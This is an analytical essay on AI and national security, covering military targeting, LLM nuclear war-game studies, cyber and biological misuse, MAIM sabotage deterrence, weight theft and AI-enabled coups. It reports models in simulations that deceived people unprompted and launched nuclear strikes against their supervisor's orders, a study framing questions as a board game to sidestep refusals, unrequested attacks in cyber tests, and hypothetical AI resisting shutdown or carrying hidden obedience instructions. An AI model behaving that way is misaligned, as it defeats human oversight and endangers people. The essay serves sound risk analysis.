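Premise 2, that researchers neglect military and national-security risks, is mostly false for biological misuse and cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has jointly funded a study of how much AI helps novices in practice. In cybersecurity, researchers have built several benchmarks, and developers regularly report on hackers who misuse their models.

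Even this area has gaps. According to Bengio and colleagues, chemical risks get fewer evaluations than biological ones. One survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards. Data on how states use AI in this area is often secret, which fits Zelikow's complaint that governments had not done enough to find out what an enemy could do. A researcher who wants a neglected problem in misuse should probably study specialised tools or hostile states rather than run more tests of what chatbots know about viruses.

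Rules for autonomous weapons aren't neglected in the ordinary sense. Government experts discuss them under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, and campaigners have sought a ban for decades. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says military AI more broadly has received growing attention since 2023 in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military use. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. In a submission to the United Nations, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, demanded a ban on all military AI.

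Autonomous weapons already get a lot of attention, so slow progress has other causes. Governments want the weapons, and by 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought the time to discuss a full ban was passing. Another paper arguing that machines shouldn't decide to kill would probably change little.

Independent testing of military systems looks neglected, and the AI Now Institute has the best explanation for it. Companies keep the details of their models secret and armies classify how they use them, so outsiders can't readily examine either. Armies may test their systems very well in private, but other researchers can't check the results or learn from the mistakes, and the public has only the army's word that a system works. Premise 2 is therefore true of independent testing but unproven for testing as a whole. Recruiting more safety researchers would help only if armies or suppliers gave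 them access, or if the researchers studied substitutes, such as the commercial models that some military software depends on.

Premise 2 is probably true for crisis stability, meaning whether AI makes rival powers more likely to strike first or escalate. Ruhl complained in 2022 that few people studied these strategic risks, and the subject has grown since then. Researchers have run war games with language models, IAPS has published a memo on software that advises commanders, and OpenAI has published a paper on AI and international security. This is still little work compared with the testing that companies do for biological misuse. But the evidence of neglect is thin, because most of it comes from people who work on the subject or raise money for it. A count of researchers and grants would be more convincing, and a funder could commission one cheaply.

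Neglect is harder to judge for agreements between states, because official diplomacy seems less neglected than the unofficial work behind it. Presidents Biden and Xi publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so the subject has had attention at the highest level. But unofficial talks between experts from rival countries depend partly on small philanthropic grants. Founders Pledge describes its own spending on these talks as money for "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms", and also pays for professors' time away from teaching so that they can work on controlling nuclear escalation. It credits years of such work for the presidents' commitment, but it is judging its own grants, and the talks could have come first without leading to the commitment. Premise 2 still looks true for this unofficial work, since a well-funded field probably wouldn't depend on a charity to free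 up its experts' time.

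## How could military use of AI start or worsen a war?

Research on crisis stability is worth doing only if AI could push rival powers towards war. It might do so by leaving leaders less time to decide, by giving commanders bad advice that they trust too much, by failing in conditions that its developers never prepared it for, or by making it politically easier for leaders to use force. The evidence is strongest for undue trust, which researchers have measured in people, and weakest for the political effect.

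### Less time to decide

Software can combine reports from satellites, drones and radar much faster than staff officers can. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Military AI could start a war even if it works perfectly, because of how the other side reacts to it. Suppose a country keeps its missiles on trucks and learns that its rival can now use AI to find and hit a truck within ten minutes. Its leaders can no longer spend an hour confirming a warning, because by then they may have no missiles left, so they let local commanders fire on their own authority. If a radar then shows a flock of birds as incoming aircraft, a crew could launch before anyone has time to call the rival's capital.

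Faster software could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need ten to analyse the warning, the leader has 20 minutes left to decide. If software does the analysis in two minutes, the leader has 28. The effect depends on whether an army uses the saved time to check the warning or to fire sooner. Kahn and colleagues say that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures in ways that shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it, which suggests that they would fire sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make failures harder to fix.

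Faster targeting can lead to more mistakes even when accuracy improves. An army that strikes 1,000 targets and misidentifies 2% of them hits 20 wrong targets. If new software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 10,000 targets, it hits 100 wrong targets, any of which could belong to a country that was not in the war.

### Undue trust in machine advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may overlook a danger because no alarm sounded, or act on a recommendation that is wrong.

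Good performance makes the problem worse. An officer might check a system's first 200 identifications of enemy missile launchers, find them all correct, and reasonably stop checking. If the system then mistook a fuel lorry across the border in a neutral country for a launcher, she would approve the strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

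Something similar happened in 2003, when two accidents involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and how its operators normally defaulted to the automatic settings.

Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Officers therefore need to know when a particular machine is likely to be right, and telling them to distrust machines would not solve the problem.

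Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. People with the least background in AI were slightly too sceptical of its advice, while people with a little background trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

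Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. According to the study's summary tables, cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations and civilians after 23%. (The rates in the text are about half as high, with a similar gap.) Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made little difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the analysed trials.

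This is some evidence that military training helps, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would get by guessing. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, so the experiment can't show how they would behave with a real missile on the way.

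### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, and its accuracy can drop sharply in conditions unlike those examples. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025), Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Even varied training data may not prevent this. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in tropical places that were in its training data, and nobody would notice until a war in the tropics.

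War makes such failures likely because the enemy tries to look unfamiliar. It paints its vehicles, builds decoys and changes its tactics once it learns what the software looks for. Software that advises on strategy has a more basic problem. No great-power crisis has ever led to nuclear use, so the software can learn about nuclear war only from theory, fiction and crises that ended without one.

A failure of this kind can start a war only if it looks deliberate to the other side. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed robot that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and returns fire, killing two soldiers. The soldiers' government has no explanation for the deaths. If the robot's owners say it malfunctioned, the government can't be sure that's true, because the owners would say the same after a deliberate attack. Many failures would be less dangerous. For example,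 a drone that can't recognise a tank may fly home.

### Lower political cost of force

One crew can supervise many drones if software does most of the flying and searching. A president who wants to raid a militia camp can then send 50 drones instead of 50 soldiers. Because the raid doesn't put her soldiers at risk, she approves it when she would otherwise have rejected it. The raid still kills people in the camp, and their allies retaliate against an embassy, endangering the people inside. She then faces pressure to respond with troops.

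Simmons-Edler and colleagues raised this worry in 2024, and added in their 2025 paper that widespread access to such weapons lowers the barriers to risky escalation. They also suggest that governments unsure how well the weapons work may seek out conflicts to test them in. They argue for these claims but do not measure them. A researcher could test the claims by comparing how often governments used force before and after acquiring armed drones, though the countries that buy drones may be those that already expected to fight.

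Restraint can also be easier when an attack destroys a machine and kills no one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he might well have gone ahead. So uncrewed weapons probably make small uses of force more common, but it is hard to say whether they make large wars more likely.

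### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied AI's strategic advice by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. A 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues used models that are now outdated, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some, and the escalation was sometimes sudden and hard to predict.

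Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Better reasoning did not remove the danger. Models sometimes deceived people without being told to, and sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A human can reject bad advice, but a veto does not protect against a system that ignores it.

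In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 two-player games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model playing the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

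Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed more between scenarios than the other models' did. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four of its games against other models. When the game had a final turn, it typically went beyond a strategic nuclear threat and won six of eight games. The deadline fixed when the crisis would end but didn't give the model less time to think, so these games don't test the effect of shorter decision times. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate their effect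 from that of the rest of the scenario.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by turning GPT-5.2's final nuclear warning in one game and its expanded nuclear campaign in another into a full exchange. The set-up also encouraged aggression. Payne told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and, in some scenarios, that an opportunity might not come again, so a model that attacked after reading this was partly responding to the prompt.

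Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models single questions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises and the rest about the spread and control of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

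The gap between Payne's 95% and Jensen's 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure is a rate per game and Jensen's is a rate per answer. Payne's 21 games had 329 turns and two players, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%. At 9% per choice, it would be 95%. Choices within a game aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a low rate per answer can still mean a high risk over a long crisis.

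Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once will see one confident recommendation and won't know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite. A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained either. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

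The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies. The sensitivity to language that Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* is harder to justify. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed player in a game, and the opponent could not retaliate. Even when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

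### Comparisons with people

These numbers would mean more if people had played the same games. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affected them considerably. Payne's study had no human players, and neither did the study by Jensen and colleagues or *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates bargaining over Greenland. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them.

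*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tests both people and AI models, but it measures how well they reason about a war game rather than how far they escalate, and a good strategist can still be dangerously aggressive. Elite players scored 92, the best model (GPT-4.1) scored 60, and average people scored 45. The models tested are now old.

Comparing the models with history is a poor substitute for comparing them with human players. The models look reckless because no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but Payne points out that this record covers only 80 years of crises and that luck may explain some of the restraint.

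### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike and that small changes in wording alter its advice, but not how often AI would cause one. For that to happen, an officer has to consult the model, the model has to recommend escalation, the officer has to accept the advice, superiors have to approve it, and the enemy has to hit back. War games with language models measure only the recommendation. Experiments like the one at West Point give some evidence about whether officers accept the advice, but nobody seems to have measured the whole sequence.

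If each of the five steps had a 20% chance, to take a figure for illustration, the sequence would end in escalation about once in 3,000 times. That risk would be small if generals used the tool twice a year, but serious if hundreds of officers used it every day. The chances of all five steps would also rise together in a crisis, when officers are tired and everyone expects an attack.

The models in these studies also differ from the ones an army would use. A military system comes with its own instructions, secret documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that each system needs separate testing. Their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, though most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled an option already on the list.

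The artificial setting can also remove safeguards. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore describe how models behave when the framing avoids their usual refusals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of models' targeting decisions, says that more abstract war games can involve less moral judgement. A model or a person who sends "level 10" against "Beta" might behave differently if shown photographs of a city.

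### AI in current wars

Armies already use AI to find targets and advise commanders. The evidence about how they use it is uneven, and much of it comes from journalists rather than the armies.

| System | Use | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Identifies targets and speeds up strikes | Its use is well documented, but its role in the Iran war rests on press reports |
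| Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Recommend targets in Gaza and search records of suspected fighters | Their use is widely reported, but accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results |
| Delta, GisArta and Kropyva (Ukraine) | Combine battlefield data and recommend actions | Kahn and colleagues cite Ukraine's defence ministry among their sources |
| Lancet (Russia) | A drone that crashes into its target | Its wide use in Ukraine is documented, but its ability to choose targets with AI is only reported |
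| A chatbot in US special operations | Misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship | CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not issued a statement |

Maven shows how much these systems change the scale of war. Before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues say AI played a key part in American attacks on thousands of targets in a short time during the war against Iran. That supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong, or whether the software or the intelligence behind it caused the errors.

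Early reports on Lavender said operators had only seconds to approve each target, which would be a clear case of undue trust under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, better software or training for operators would have changed little, because the commanders had already chosen how much risk civilians should bear.

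The false report about the Chinese ship is the case most relevant to escalation between major powers. If CNN's account is right, it is a better warning than any of the simulations because it involved real officers and a real rival. But it is only one case, and the boarding never took place.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI started or widened any of these wars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the risks were already visible in deployed systems, but their examples of escalation, such as the border patrol, are hypothetical. The evidence that AI makes war faster and leads to errors is stronger than the evidence that it turns crises into wars.

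### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

These commitments cover the final decision but not necessarily the information behind it. Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning. A screen shows, with 94% confidence, that an attack is under way and lists three options, each of which includes a nuclear launch. If she picks one, a human has made the decision and her country has kept its promise, but the software's assessment and list of options have largely determined her choice.

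The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI organising the incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. This doesn't give AI the power to launch anything, but it means that a mistake in an AI summary of ordinary battlefield data could reach the people who decide on nuclear use.

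Governments also have a reason to weaken their commitments to human control in a crisis. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. An enemy can't hope that a machine programmed to retaliate will hold back, as a frightened president might. But a false alarm would then be much more dangerous, since nobody could call off the response.

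## How could AI help attackers or upset the balance between states?

AI can endanger a state even if its own army never uses it. Criminals or a hostile government could use AI to break into computer networks or to make a biological weapon. A rival state could use it to invent weapons faster than anyone can adapt to them. Researchers have tested whether existing models can help with hacking or biological weapons, but most of what they say about faster weapons development concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

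### Cyberattacks

Publicly known cyberattacks between states have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, thinks the main reason is a shortage of experts, which AI could relieve. Suppose 20 specialists need six months to break into one electricity company and learn how to shut it down. A government that wanted to shut down 30 companies on the same day would need 600 specialists. If AI did most of the work, the same 20 might prepare all 30 attacks, and a whole country could lose power at once.

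In one test using simulated networks, the UK AI Security Institute evaluated an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

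Nobody had asked the models to carry out this attack, so the rates reflect whether they chose to do it as well as whether they could. The test also can't measure how often a criminal using the public version would get into a real company, where staff might notice an intruder and cut off access. But such systems can break into real companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Seven months earlier, it had treated a newly launched model as High, the level below, for the first time. The designation is OpenAI's own judgement of what the model can do, not a measure of the harm attackers have done. OpenAI restricts the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Criminals would gain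 much more if another developer released an equally capable model without those limits.

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own software, but they then have to fix those flaws. A large software company might repair one overnight, while a hospital with an old scanner may have to wait months for the manufacturer, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. AI could therefore make well-run companies safer while putting hospitals and waterworks at greater risk. In 2025, Hodgson, Horton and Malone wrote in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* that the precise capabilities and timing of AI-enabled attacks were unknown, but advised governments to prepare for them anyway.

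### Biological weapons

In biology, the worry is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert. The most direct evidence is a randomized trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, which used mid-2025 models. It found no significant difference on its main outcome between novices who had AI help and those who did not.

This result counts against the claim that those models turned novices into capable laboratory workers, but a trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of 76 people succeed without AI and 12 of 77 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but if AI made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven, which is too often for statisticians to normally call it significant.

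The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. A trial of novices can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state laboratory. Trained scientists already know how to handle cells and equipment, so they might gain more than a beginner would from a model's advice on a difficult research problem.

### RAND's five problems

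Misuse is one of five dangers that RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd identified in a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a subcommittee of the US Senate:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't strike back in the same way.
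2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a country powerful, for instance by favouring armies that find targets over armies that hide.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs how to develop dangerous weapons. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it, but says progress in related fields is making that easier too.
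4. Artificial entities: AGI might act independently, against its designers' intentions, and resist being turned off.
5. Instability: The race to build AGI might lead to war, because governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

The first two problems call for different policies. If a wonder weapon would be decisive, a government has a strong reason to reach AGI first. But Mitre also points out that adopting a military technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with his jaw wired shut. If the same holds for AGI, a country that gets it a year late but trains its officers well could end up stronger than the inventor.

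NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's remarks, warns that progress on one problem can also make another worse. For example, a government might move its best model to a secret military site to keep it from terrorists. Its rival's spies would then be unable to monitor the project and might assume the worst.

### Faster military science

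Pruet and colleagues expect AI to change relations between states in three ways. It could alter how states use force and deter attacks, which resources make them powerful, and how well they understand their rivals. Their main example of the first change is the tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research, which could expose the nuclear-armed submarines that three NATO countries and Russia rely on for deterrence.

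If the speed-up began in 2030, navies would have a century's worth of new science by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first deployed, science would already be 50 years past the level expected, without the speed-up, by the time that submarine retires.

Deterrence could weaken long before anyone could find every submarine. A government that expected a rival to be able to find its hidden missiles in five years might put its other missiles on higher alert, or provoke a confrontation while it could still retaliate. The rival would see these preparations and might make its own.

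The tenfold increase is an assumption rather than a forecast. Researchers already use AI to pick out a submarine's magnetic traces from background noise and to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such superconductors would make very sensitive detectors easier to deploy, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. Even if AI designed a perfect sensor, a navy would still have to build thousands and place them in the sea. Faster science could also help submarines avoid detection, for instance through quieter hulls and better decoys.

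Scientists disagree about whether AI will speed up research. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI might slow progress by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science, and they want AI companies to help provide more. They work for OpenAI, which benefits if governments see its technology as strategically vital, but their request for measurements is still sensible.

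AI could also expose secrets without anyone stealing them. A British intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a method for exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A model that is good at mathematics could rediscover a secret code-breaking method or a principle behind a weapon. If it did so inside a small data centre, other countries might not notice. States could then lose secrets and also find it harder to predict what their rivals will do.

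### When a weaker state might attack

Whether fast AI progress leads to war depends partly on how suddenly its benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. The lagging country can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI before the gap becomes dangerous.

Let *p* be the chance that the leader will gain dominance if the weaker country waits, *L* the weaker country's loss if that happens, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent the leader's dominance, and *C* the weaker country's loss from the attack itself. If the weaker country waits, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, its expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, because the attack may fail. It therefore does better by attacking if *psL* is greater than *C*.

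Suppose *C* is 10 and *s* is one half. If AI brings gradual benefits and *L* is only 15, attacking is never worthwhile, because *psL* can't exceed 7.5. If AI brings sudden dominance and *L* is 200, attacking becomes worthwhile once *p* is above 10%. Since nobody can measure *p*, frightened officials would have to guess it, and a guess of 12% when the true value was 2% could start a war.

Pruet and colleagues give military planning as an example of how a small improvement might bring a sudden advantage. Suppose an army leaves a supply route open to lure its enemy into a trap that closes after five decisions. A planner who can see four decisions ahead will take the route and be trapped, but one who can see five ahead will avoid it.

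The leading country also has reasons to hurry. RAND researchers built a mathematical model in which states weigh the perceived benefits of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks, including uncontrolled AI and war. The model suggests that states' incentives will continue to favour acceleration, though it doesn't capture the race's full complexity.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the weaker side's urge to attack to encourage restraint. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The United States and China might sabotage each other's projects, and Russia might sabotage either. A saboteur could begin by secretly corrupting a model's training and move on to cyberattacks or missile strikes against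 data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

If a rival built a superintelligence and controlled it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, every country would be in danger. The leading country should therefore expect others to sabotage its project before it finishes, which gives it less reason to race. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who the saboteur was.

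A saboteur needs to know when to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously, as a reason to intervene. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to design a new model or to answer customers' questions. MAIM therefore depends on spying at first. Later, states could allow inspections, perhaps by an AI that examines a site's code and reports only whether the site complies with an agreement. The plan also calls for data centres far from cities and for clear warnings about how sabotage would escalate.

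Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could monitor each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can achieve more with less hardware. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, surprised American officials for this reason. The work is also spread across many laboratories, which makes it harder to monitor. And a spy close enough to monitor a project may be close enough to steal from it, so the rival can't tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or to gain an advantage in AI.

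Imperfect spying is dangerous because it can lead a country to attack harmless sites. Suppose one of a rival's 100 large data centres houses a dangerous project, and spies would recognise it 90% of the time but also mistake 5% of the harmless sites for dangerous ones. On average, they would flag about five harmless sites and 0.9 dangerous ones, so an attack on a flagged site would hit a harmless one about 85% of the time.

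Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's inspections would help. They are probably right about the inspections. But states can sabotage data centres long before they agree to inspections, and a doctrine that treats sabotage as self-defence may make them more willing to act on bad information.

Critics also doubt that states would have time to respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis writes that an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree to intervene earlier if necessary. An earlier limit would leave more time but cause more false alarms, because it would also cover more ordinary research. CNAS (2026) adds that AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment or in a way that outsiders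 can observe.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that sabotage may not be enough of a punishment to deter a country. The country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so if there is any chance that the sabotage will fail, it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its rivals could go on to harsher measures. But if sabotage alone isn't frightening enough, deterrence depends on the country's fear of those harsher measures, which could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

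An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects more generally that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own. For example, a state that expects others to hold back could gain by hiding a project, while a state that expects others to hide projects could gain by attacking early. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence system that is easier to verify. MAIM therefore doesn't have to be stable permanently, but a war could still start within a few unstable years.

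*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether one country would get far enough ahead to provoke such attacks, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a short lead into a very long one. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. This is a good reason to expect governments to prepare, but a president would still have to decide to bomb another nuclear power's data centre because of something that had not happened yet.

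Some critics say that MAIM can't work without a precise limit that everyone knows. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and their argument is stronger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Many things could explain that restraint, but it can at least exist under a vague threat.

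### Theft of model weights

A country that is behind in AI could also steal the leader's model. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice for months. The stolen copy runs without the owner's monitoring and filters, which remain on the owner's computers. The thief can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

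Someone who steals the largest models still needs many advanced chips to run them at scale, so theft is more useful to a government than to a small gang, although a government could give access to a group it supports. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to well-resourced states.

Better security helps against criminals and terrorists, but its effect on relations between major powers is less certain. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, making a laboratory impossible for spies to enter might make an attack on it more likely. Hendrycks has argued for concentrating on keeping model weights away from terrorists, which he considers more important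 than the much harder task of keeping them from superpowers. But once a superpower has a copy, terrorists might get the weights from there, because the superpower's own security may be no better.

### Seizure of power inside a state

A small group could also use AI against its own country. The experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to watch their citizens, suppress dissent and concentrate decisions among fewer people. A democracy could face a similar danger if its leaders needed fewer people to carry out their orders.

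Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. She needs police officers to arrest her opponents, soldiers to guard the parliament, and civil servants to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, she has to leave. Now suppose software reads private messages to find likely opponents, drones guard the parliament, and AI does most of the civil servants' work. She may need only the few people who control those systems. Someone who trains the military's models might even take power without her, if he could hide an instruction in them to obey him in a crisis.

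This argument is based on how people have stopped coups in the past, and there is no known case of AI replacing those people. That would require an army to rely on AI far more than armies do now, and without independent checks. But it becomes more plausible as governments automate more of their work, and a perfectly obedient model would make the danger worse.

Measures against foreign enemies can increase the risk that officials use AI to seize power. If only a dozen officials may use the most powerful model, spies have fewer people to bribe, but an official who misuses it is also less likely to be noticed. A successful plot could even leave the state better armed and harder to attack from outside, while its citizens lost any say in how it was run. None of Mitre's five problems covers this risk.

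## Are national-security risks larger than the other two?

Premise 3 is that national-security risks are the largest that AI poses, ahead of both misalignment and societal harms. War, cyberattacks, biological weapons and coups could all do enormous damage, but that alone doesn't show that these risks are larger than the other two. People who believe the premise usually start from what a state could gain or lose in a race for advanced AI.

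### The argument from stakes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In outline, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI may give one state a decisive military advantage.
2. Rival states will therefore compete to get it first.
3. Competition makes war between great powers more likely and makes developers less careful.
4. So AI's national-security risks are larger than its other risks.

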